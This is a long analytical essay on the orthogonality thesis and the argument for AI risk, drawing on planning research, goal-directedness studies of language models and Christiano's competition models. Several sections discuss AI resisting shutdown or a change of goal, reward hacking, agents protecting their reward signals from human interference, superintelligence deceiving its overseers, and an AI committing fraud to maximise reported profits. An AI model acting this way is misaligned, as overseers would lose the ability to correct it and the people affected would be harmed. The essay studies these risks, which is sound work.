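Beren Millidge's doubts about agents that can switch goals depend on a distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, which Millidge sets out in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out what to do when a situation arises, for example by searching through plans on a world model. An amortised optimiser learns an amortised policy in advance, which maps situations to good actions, and then only has to apply it. Learning the policy takes a lot of computation, but the agent spreads that computation over every later decision.

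Suppose Rob the delivery robot only ever fetches coffee. He could replace planning with a table that lists one action for each combination of his position, whether he has coffee, and whether Sam wants it. The table has 16 entries, including these four for when Sam wants coffee:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| At the coffee shop without coffee | Pick up coffee |
| At the coffee shop with coffee | Move clockwise |
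| At Sam's office with coffee | Deliver coffee |
| At Sam's office without coffee | Move anticlockwise |

Rob now looks up one entry per step instead of searching. But the table contains nothing about the mail, so if his goal changes to delivering it, he will keep fetching coffee. He can't work out a new table from the old one, because the old one doesn't record where any action leads. He needs either a world model to plan with or a lot of new practice.

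A value function, which stores the reward an agent can expect from each state, has the same weakness. At the coffee shop with coffee in hand, Rob is two steps from finishing the coffee errand, but knowing this doesn't help him deliver mail. *Orthogonality is expensive* cites the original deep Q-learning programs as a more extreme case. They learn everything from one reward signal, so they pick up only the facts that help earn that reward, and they can't recover the rest later.

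A chess program that plans by searching can play extremely well with only the rules and a great deal of computing time, while an amortised player has to learn from millions of games. A planner can also handle unfamiliar situations, whereas a learned policy becomes unreliable far from its training data. But Millidge reports that direct planning struggles in worlds with many possible actions, chance events or hidden information.

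Many successful programs therefore combine the two. AlphaGo, for instance, searches using a learned policy to suggest moves and a learned value function to judge positions. Suppose a game offers 30 moves at each turn and the policy reliably narrows them to 3. Looking six moves ahead then means examining 3^6 = 729 lines of play instead of 30^6 = 729 million. If the objective changed to losing as quickly as possible, the rules and the search procedure would still work, but the old suggestions would be useless. The search would be a million times slower until the agent learned new ones. An agent can therefore have three separate parts and still lose most of its efficiency when its objective changes.

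People seem to be hybrids too. Millidge cites cognitive science research suggesting that people act from habit when a task is familiar or their minds are overloaded, and plan when a task is new and they have energy to spare.

### The cost of staying flexible

Millidge pictures these designs as points on a trade-off curve. At one end is an agent with fully separate parts. It can take on any goal, but it has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need, and it can't exploit patterns that occur in only one task. At the other end is a policy that does one thing with few resources. Real agents lie in between, and Millidge thinks the slope of the curve will shape the future of AI. There may be a very large number of narrow systems if generality takes many extra resources, but one or a few general systems could dominate if it takes few.

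The essay doesn't measure the slope, but two results described earlier give a rough idea of it. Jin and colleagues' extra factor of S, the number of states, comes from preparing for all possible reward functions, nearly all of which are patternless. On 13 tasks that researchers had chosen, Touati and colleagues' agents scored 85% as high as agents that knew their rewards in training. Generality may therefore reduce efficiency greatly for arbitrary objectives but fairly little for ordinary ones.

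Commenters on *Orthogonality is expensive* replied that the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents people could build, not which agents they could easily redirect to new goals. Millidge agreed that "orthogonality" was a poor name and suggested "well-factoredness". The commenters are right about the thesis, since a designer who can write Rob a table for coffee can also write one for mail, or for the pointless goal of taking coffee to the laboratory, and Rob would follow each table equally quickly.

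This reply is weaker if some goals are harder to learn habits for. An amortised policy needs examples of success or a usable reward signal, and some goals provide far more of these than others. One commenter suggests that models trained on human writing have a limited kind of orthogonality, because they are good at any goal a person might plausibly have. Such a model might do worse at an alien goal. Making paperclips is not an alien goal, since people have made them for more than a century.

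### How holding a goal could cost efficiency

Strong orthogonality would be hard to defend if some goals made an agent less efficient simply because it held them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano describes several ways this could happen.

Competition inside an agent could make a fixed goal less efficient. A powerful agent may contain many processes that use its memory and computing time, and some could come to spread at the expense of the agent's goal, much as a department may seek a larger budget even if this doesn't help the company. An agent with a fixed goal would have to keep suppressing these processes. An agent that wanted only to expand its influence could let the competition change its internal character, and would need fewer resources for control. Christiano adds that any competent agent might need this control anyway, in which case a fixed goal would require few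 extra resources.

An agent might also lose efficiency if its learning algorithm naturally leads it to pursue sensory signals. Suppose an agent learns to maximise the number of paperclips its camera shows. It could succeed by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. To make it pursue real paperclips, its designers might have to devote part of its resources to checking the camera's images against the world. If the checks always took 10% of its resources, the agent could be at most 90% as efficient as one that cared only about its camera, and it would fail Yudkowsky's 95% standard. If the checks took a fixed amount of computation, the percentage lost would shrink towards zero as the agent's resources grew.

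Yudkowsky reports that Christiano also takes a stronger possibility seriously, though he doesn't think it's the most likely one. Perhaps only some tractable goals can remain stable in a powerful bounded agent, for example because training can properly supervise only goals about sensory data. That would rule out human welfare as a goal, as well as paperclips, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to build a benevolent AI.

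The remaining inefficiency, which Christiano sees in complicated goals, arises because a goal has to shape behaviour at some level of detail. Rob's wheels turn the same way whether he is carrying coffee or mail, but his route depends on his goal. If an agent with a million gigabytes of memory devoted 0.0000001% of it to its goal, it would have one megabyte for that goal. That is plenty for "make paperclips" but might be too little for everything people value.

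Christiano offers these as possibilities, mainly to show how little anyone knows. He says he would not be especially confident in orthogonality even if he couldn't think of a plausible counterexample.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) challenges the division between goals and intelligence more directly. Taylor argues that as agents become more intelligent, their values change along with their beliefs, but the agents don't all converge on the same values. On this view, an agent can't be neatly separated into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

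The argument from bounded rationality is that real agents differ from the ideal agents that defenders of orthogonality often describe. An ideal agent updates its beliefs by the laws of probability and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. It can do this with any utility function, which seems to support orthogonality. No real agent can carry out these calculations exactly in a complex world. Real agents use shortcuts, and their preferences may not fit any utility function. As they become more intelligent, they have a reason to remove the inconsistencies in their preferences, which changes what they want.

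For example, suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. If it starts with C, it pays for B, then for A, then for C again, so it has spent $3 and still has C. It can prevent this by reversing any one of its three preferences. Each reversal gives a different consistent ranking, so two agents that both fix the problem can end up with different values.

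Values can also change when an agent's concepts do. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Geraschenko asks whether a paperclip maximiser might change what it counts as a paperclip after learning that static electricity can hold papers together. Facts about electricity don't settle what counts as a paperclip, so the agent would have to decide how to extend its goal.

The best reply to the argument from inconsistent preferences is that a limited agent can still have a clear goal. A weak chess program and a strong one both aim for checkmate, and a better search doesn't change that aim. The argument applies to minds that start with muddled values, as people do, but it doesn't show that every bounded agent must start that way.

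Changing concepts are a harder case than chess, because the rules of chess are fixed and people's understanding of the world isn't. However, people whom aliens paid to make paperclips would also have to work out what counted as one. If agents that want paperclips face the same problem as agents paid to make them, then the problem is part of the goal's own difficulty, and strong orthogonality survives. A defender of obliqueness can answer that the paid workers' beliefs about what the aliens would reward would also shift as they learned more. This is a good reason to expect goals to drift, but drift need not make an agent inefficient, since an agent whose idea of a paperclip slowly changes could still be extremely good at making whatever it currently counts as one.

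### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* extends Taylor's thesis by predicting which way values will drift. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but denies "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such an agent is a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. It argues that agents that directly value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to win.

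The essay argues partly from biology. A shell or a claw helps an animal in one kind of environment, while intelligence helps in many, so an agent that values intelligence keeps improving a widely useful tool. The essay also argues that goals tend to broaden as minds become more capable. In people, an evolved urge to explore the next valley has grown into a desire to map radiation from the early universe.

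The essay accepts that a paperclip maximiser would also improve its own intelligence, since that leads to more paperclips. But it argues that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives survive reflection and new knowledge, and that an agent with a narrow goal must do extra work to preserve its concept of a paperclip.

How much the extra work matters depends on whether it grows with the agent. Suppose two agents start out equal and reinvest everything they gain. One grows by 10% a year and the other, because of the extra work, by 9.9%. After a century, the faster agent is about 10% larger, and after a thousand years it is about two and a half times as large. If the extra work took a fixed amount of computation, the difference in growth rates would shrink as the agents grew.

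Competition doesn't always favour more intelligence, because thinking uses energy. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points out that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and suggests that huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might outcompete very clever ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and that people could easily change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

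The author takes more seriously the possibility that a paperclip maximiser could win once and then prevent any further competition. The essay argues that such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its successors and watch for new threats. This is a good reason to think the agent would have to stay intelligent, but not that it would stop wanting paperclips. Selection pressure is also evidence about which agents will exist, while strong orthogonality concerns how capable an agent with a given goal could be. Agents with a particular goal could lose nearly every real competition by a narrow margin and still be very intelligent.

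### Skill tied to a goal, a family of goals or a domain

Writers on both sides often treat any specialised skill as evidence about orthogonality. It matters what the skill is tied to.

| Skill tied to | Still works for | Fails for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | That goal only | Other goals in the same world | Rob's coffee table |
| A family of goals | Goals of the same kind | Other kinds of goal in the same world | Counting the boxes on targets in Sokoban |
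| A domain | Any goal in that world | Other worlds | An accurate map of a maze |

The bundling view predicts that skill is tied to a single goal. Skill tied to a domain doesn't undermine the argument from swapping objectives, which is mainly about changing the goal within one world. If skill is tied to a family of goals, how much this matters depends on how wide the family is. For example, a skill that covers every manufacturing goal would serve a paperclip maker and a vaccine maker equally well.

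### Planning inside Sokoban networks

An agent trained on a single reward can learn more than a set of habits. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban over 250 million moves without being given an explicit world model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity how the agent would later step onto each square and push boxes off it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

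The researchers then changed the agent's plans by altering the network's activity to favour a long path over a short one. They did this in 200 levels where the agent could take either path, and in 200 where it could push a box along either path. The table shows how often the agent solved the level using the long path, with ranges covering the network's three layers.

| Plan altered | Using the probes' signals | Using random signals |
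|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network with the same architecture. They identified 59 channels (grids of internal values) that hold planned moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that extend the plans encode where each move leads, so the network has learned part of a world model.

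Some of this skill is reusable. The network's input includes the targets' positions, so it can pursue a new goal whenever the targets move. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening the plan-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

In other ways, the network's goal and search are mixed. The channels that hold the plan also work somewhat like a value function, with positive signals spreading from targets and negative ones from obstacles. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the other routes. This tendency therefore comes from how the search runs, and a designer could not reverse it by replacing a separate objective.

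This is good evidence that training can build part of a goal into a search. The skill appears to be tied to the general goal of putting boxes on targets rather than to one arrangement of targets. Neither team retrained its network for a different kind of goal, such as pushing the boxes as far apart as possible, so it is unclear how much of the skill would carry over. Neither team compared its network with an equally large one that kept its goal separate from the search, so the results don't show that building in part of the goal made the search more efficient.

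### Giving language models different goals

A language model accepts goals in ordinary words, so researchers can change its goal without retraining it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their skills for a goal. They tested each skill separately, calculated how well a model would do if it used those skills fully, and compared this with its actual performance:

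goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after taking imprecise measurements of their heights. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

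The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their skills fully, and they often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

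A model can therefore have a skill and still fail to apply it fully when a new goal calls for it, a shortfall that the three-part picture leaves out. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, a narrow family of goals, and today's models are much more capable than the ones tested.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to changing only the goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to move through grids with walls to a goal square. It chose the best move less often on larger and more crowded grids. Its performance did not change significantly when they swapped the start and the goal, which gave it a new destination at the same distance, or when they rotated or reflected the grid.

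Keys had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, a difference that could be chance.

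The attraction to keys looks like a habit that is useful for many goals and slightly harmful for this one. However, the prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that the key mattered. Either way, the harm was small, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs on the grids with a key and no door.

None of these four studies compares how competent the same kind of agent becomes when trained in the same world on very different objectives. In Sokoban, researchers could train one network to put boxes on targets, another to push them far apart and a third to arrange them in a line, then compare each with the best available solver for its objective. Swapping the rewards afterwards would show how much skill each network kept. Touati and colleagues' experiments are closer to this design, but their 85% figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether preparing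 for many objectives reduces performance more on strange objectives than on familiar ones.

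## Which objectives the argument for AI risk needs

People who worry about AI use the orthogonality thesis mainly as a step in a larger argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, here the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that such an AI would put humanity's survival at risk.

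The argument for AI risk doesn't need the full orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligent AI could have only ten goals, and one of them would lead it to kill everyone, there would still be a risk. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the premise that matters is that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and that the full thesis may be stronger than this.

The risk is substantial only if there is some objective that an agent can pursue competently, that would cause great harm if pursued competently, and that AI development has a realistic chance of producing.

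| Objective | Can an agent make progress? | Would competent pursuit cause great harm? | Could AI development produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random score for every possible plan | Hardly any | Unclear | No, because the list of scores is too long |
| A file whose hash is all zeros | Probably not | Possibly, if the agent seized computers for its search | Very unlikely |
| A number of apples that is both even and odd | No | Possibly, if the agent kept trying | Very unlikely |
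| As many paperclips as possible | Yes | Yes | Unlikely in exactly this form |
| The highest score on a flawed measure of success | Usually | Depends on the measure and the agent's power | Yes |

The argument for AI risk doesn't need the objectives in the first three rows. Random scoring functions make up nearly all of the average in the no-free-lunch theorems, but no developer could write one down for a large set of plans. A general search that fails on these functions could still be very good at finding plans for making paperclips.

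An agent with a hash goal or a contradictory goal could do great damage by pursuing its subgoals, even if it never reached its final goal. The argument for AI risk can still leave these goals out, because developers have little reason to build an agent that pursues them.

The size of the risk depends on how likely each objective is and how dangerous it would be:

risk = Σ over objectives G of P(AI has G) × P(catastrophe if AI has G).

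The number of goals an AI could have does not determine the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an AI could have any of a million goals, but developers give it a harmless one 99.9% of the time. The risk is then at most 0.1%. If only ten goals were possible, but half of all AIs ended up with one that led to catastrophe, the risk would be 50%.

### What someone who denies the thesis must claim

Stuart Armstrong tries to show how much a critic of orthogonality has to deny. *General purpose intelligence* lists seven claims that follow if no efficient agent could have some goal G. Among other things, the imagined designer and the million-year society would fail, no reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue G, no evolutionary pressure could produce one, and a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself.

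Armstrong notes that these claims all follow from the first one, that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, so they show how strong that claim is without adding separate evidence against it. The claim about a human society is the most useful for the risk argument. A society devoted to paperclips would clearly be good at making them, so at least one possible agent with that goal is as capable as a society. This leaves open whether an AI with that goal could match the best AI with a different one.

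Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could fail for AIs that people might actually build. Under "incompleteness", people could never build a superintelligence with goals from some large categories. Under "convergence", every superintelligence that people built would end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence is much harder to defend, because it would have to happen even if designers knew about it and tried to prevent it. Armstrong quotes an online commentator whose question implies that a chess computer wouldn't start feeding the hungry, however good it became.

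Armstrong also describes ways to make a capable AI serve a goal G that it does not share. A person at gunpoint will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. A designer could similarly pair a capable system whose goal is to survive with a simple one that measures progress towards G and would erase the capable system if it made too little. A committee of human-level AIs devoted to G could also supervise a superintelligence. A critic who denies that the committee could succeed must hold that a superintelligence would always trick its overseers, in which case people would be safe only if the superintelligence's own goals were good.

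A single exception would refute the claim that intelligence can go with every goal. But to show that there is no risk, a critic would have to rule out every harmful goal that AI development might produce. Many objections to the claim could therefore be correct, and AI could still be almost as dangerous.

### From possible to likely

A common criticism is that defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that a dangerous AI is possible and then treat it as likely. The word "orthogonal" makes this easy because many people take it to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. The wording of Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* is similarly ambiguous. The paper starts from the claim that intelligent agents with almost any goal "can exist", and argues that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals of agents that people could build. A reader could take this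 to mean that the goals of real AIs will vary widely, but the arguments only support the claim that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

A computer will run a program that deletes all its files, but we can infer little from this about how often programmers release such programs. If nearly all developers want a harmless AI, and a harmless AI is not much harder to build than a harmful one, most AIs could be harmless even though the thesis is true.

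This criticism is correct about what the thesis can show by itself, and defenders of the thesis partly agree. Armstrong says its relevance for AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky says the thesis has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser.

The case that harmful goals are likely must rest on evidence about how people build AI. Dung points to reinforcement learning, where programs often become very good at earning a reward that does not match what their designers wanted. For example, some video-game programs collect points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Developers therefore do produce programs that competently pursue unintended objectives, at least in small artificial worlds. Dung concludes that the risk of catastrophe is significant if superintelligence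 is likely and giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and calls both "strong assumptions".

Counting possible goals is a poor substitute for this evidence because, even if most possible goals are harmful, training does not choose among them at random. Thorstad made this argument about Turner and colleagues' reward functions.

### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the risk argument but think the conclusion does not follow, because each premise uses a different meaning of "intelligence". An AI that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which covers nearly everything people can think about. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

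Müller and Cannon then test each meaning of intelligence in both premises. With general intelligence, an AI could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might decide that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. With purely instrumental intelligence, it might be like a superhuman Go program, which models only the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, the program would have to reason about the world beyond the board and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

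In the three-part agent, the world model can grow without changing the objective. Suppose the Go program's world model grows to include people, electricity and the program's own code. The program can now predict that it will win fewer games if someone turns it off or if it adopts a kinder goal. It scores both outcomes with its existing objective, so it tries to avoid both.

Häggström (2021) gives much the same reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A paperclip maximiser could consider devoting itself to ecosystems instead, but it would judge the change by how many paperclips resulted. Häggström thinks all intelligence is instrumental, so the risk argument needs only one sense of "intelligence". Dung adds that understanding morality is different from caring about it, so a superintelligence could write excellent papers on ethics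 and still want only paperclips.

These replies work best for an agent with one clear and stable objective. People often revise their goals because they are unsure what they want, and an AI whose training gave it muddled goals might do the same. Its new goals would not necessarily be better for people.

Even an agent with a clear goal might change it. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to protect ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser agrees. The maximiser works out that agreeing will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases like this against the claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal in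 every environment. These cases do not refute the weaker claim that each combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment. Goal changes like this also offer little protection against dangerous AI, since a powerful AI could use the same threat to impose a harmful goal.

Häggström accepts that the risk argument would be in trouble if three controversial views in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, which holds that sincerely judging an act to be right involves some motivation to do it.

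Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. If an AI declared that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but the people would still be dead. Häggström adds that objective morality might not favour human survival. If pleasure were all that mattered, a moral AI might replace people with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

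Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very serious damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. So they object mainly to the argument from superintelligence, and much less to the idea that AI is dangerous.

### How bundling would affect the risk

If the bundling view is right and an efficient agent's skill is tied to its goals, the risk could be lower or higher. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues from a version of this view that paperclip scenarios are "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate.

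If AIs are competent only at objectives close to the ones in their training, a literal paperclip maximiser is less likely to be a threat. There is some evidence for this limit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues found that language models had skills they did not use, and Arghal and colleagues' model collected useless keys. But OpenAI's general-purpose models had some success at designing proteins. A person might plausibly set any of the goals in these examples, so they provide little evidence about how well models would pursue truly alien ones.

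A familiar goal can also be harmful. The video-game programs that moved in circles were pursuing exactly the reward they were trained on. An AI that maximised a company's reported profits would have plenty of relevant training data, and might find that fraud worked best. Bundling search ability with familiar goals would reduce the danger from bizarre goals but not from slightly wrong ones.

Dung considers it an open question whether many different rewards could train an AI to handle a broad range of complex, real-world tasks. If only certain rewards could, that would indirectly limit the goals such an AI could have. Whether this limit reduced the risk would depend on which rewards worked. For example, an AI whose competence depended on valuing its own survival might resist attempts to turn it off.

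In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano says that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, "perhaps very bad news". If agents that seek influence for its own sake are the most efficient, competition will favour them over agents that care about people. If powerful agents can pursue only sensory signals, such as a reward, they may try to protect those signals from human interference. In either case, paperclip maximisers would be less likely, but the overall risk could be higher.

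### Why a benevolent AI also depends on the thesis

Yudkowsky wants the orthogonality thesis to support two practical claims: people can build a benevolent AI, and an AI they build wrongly will not become benevolent on its own. The first claim requires human-friendly goals to be tractable. He applies the same bribe test to these goals as to paperclips. A kind AI is possible to the extent that people could work out how to be kind to someone if offered a billion dollars to do it.

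Someone who rejects orthogonality therefore has to say which goals an intelligent agent can have. If human-friendly goals are not among them, developers could be unable to build a capable AI that cares about people, even if they made no mistakes.

Christiano thinks search is more likely to lose efficiency for human values than for paperclips, which fits the possible limits he describes. A short program can count paperclips, but nobody has managed to write down everything people value, so if search is less efficient for complicated goals, that would mainly affect human values. Human values would also be a problem if search were efficient only for sensory goals, because a camera can't directly measure whether someone's life is going well.

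Armstrong argues that if any person has ever had a particular goal, developers who could build human-level AI could probably build one with that goal, for example by digitally copying that person's brain. This is good evidence that human values are compatible with human-level intelligence. But Christiano's doubts are about efficiency, and people have never had to compete with anything much more intelligent than themselves.

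### When a small loss of efficiency matters

Christiano's toy race, in which a project with a 5% productivity handicap wins about 48% of the time, shows how much a handicap could matter. If h is the handicap and k is the factor by which a project's productivity typically varies, the handicapped project's chance of winning is

P(win) = Φ( ln(1 − h) / (√2 × ln k) ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The √2 is there because both projects vary. With h = 0.05 and k = 2, x is −0.051/0.980 = −0.052, and Φ(−0.052) is 47.9%. The table shows the results for other values.

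| Handicap | Productivity varies by a factor of 1.1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 48% | 49% |
| 10% | 22% | 46% | 48% |
| 50% | Less than 1 in a million | 24% | 36% |
| 90% | Practically zero | 0.9% | 12% |

A small handicap matters most when luck has little effect on the outcome. If productivity typically varies by only 10%, a 5% handicap reduces the chance of winning from 50% to 35%.

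A handicap also matters more when a project has more rivals. With a typical variation of a factor of 2, a project with a 5% handicap and nine equally good rivals wins about 8.9% of the time, compared with 10% without the handicap. It loses about a ninth of its chance of winning, whereas in a two-way race it would lose only about a twenty-fourth. The loss is smaller for a project that is already far ahead. One that would otherwise beat a single rival 95% of the time still wins about 94.4% of the time with the handicap. Christiano, after taking his other views into account, puts the overall loss from a 5% handicap at perhaps "tenths of a percent".

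The same calculation applies if the project with the harmful goal is the handicapped one. If productivity varies by a factor of 2, a paperclip maximiser would have to be about 90% less efficient than its rival before its chance of winning fell to around 1%. The argument for AI risk therefore doesn't need strong orthogonality to be exactly true.

Christiano considers a different kind of contest in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, where safe and unsafe AI systems both reinvest what they earn. If unsafe systems were ten times as productive, he estimates that their influence relative to everyone else's would grow by a factor of 30 to 1,000 per decade. For example, if resources in unsafe systems grew continuously at 40% a year while most others grew at 4%, the factor would be about 37. If resources in unsafe systems grew at 4.4% instead, their relative influence would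 rise by only about 4% in a decade.

Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but probably could not handle a tenfold one. If researchers preferred to work on safe projects, or governments made unsafe ones slightly more expensive to run, that might cancel a small advantage. A tenfold advantage would require very strict controls, because even a small investment in unsafe systems could quickly give them major influence over the world.

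Even a tenfold handicap might be acceptable if the safe project had a long lead and progress was very fast. In Christiano's example, the leading project would need ten weeks to take over the world instead of one, which would matter only if a rival was close behind. He considers this scenario unlikely.
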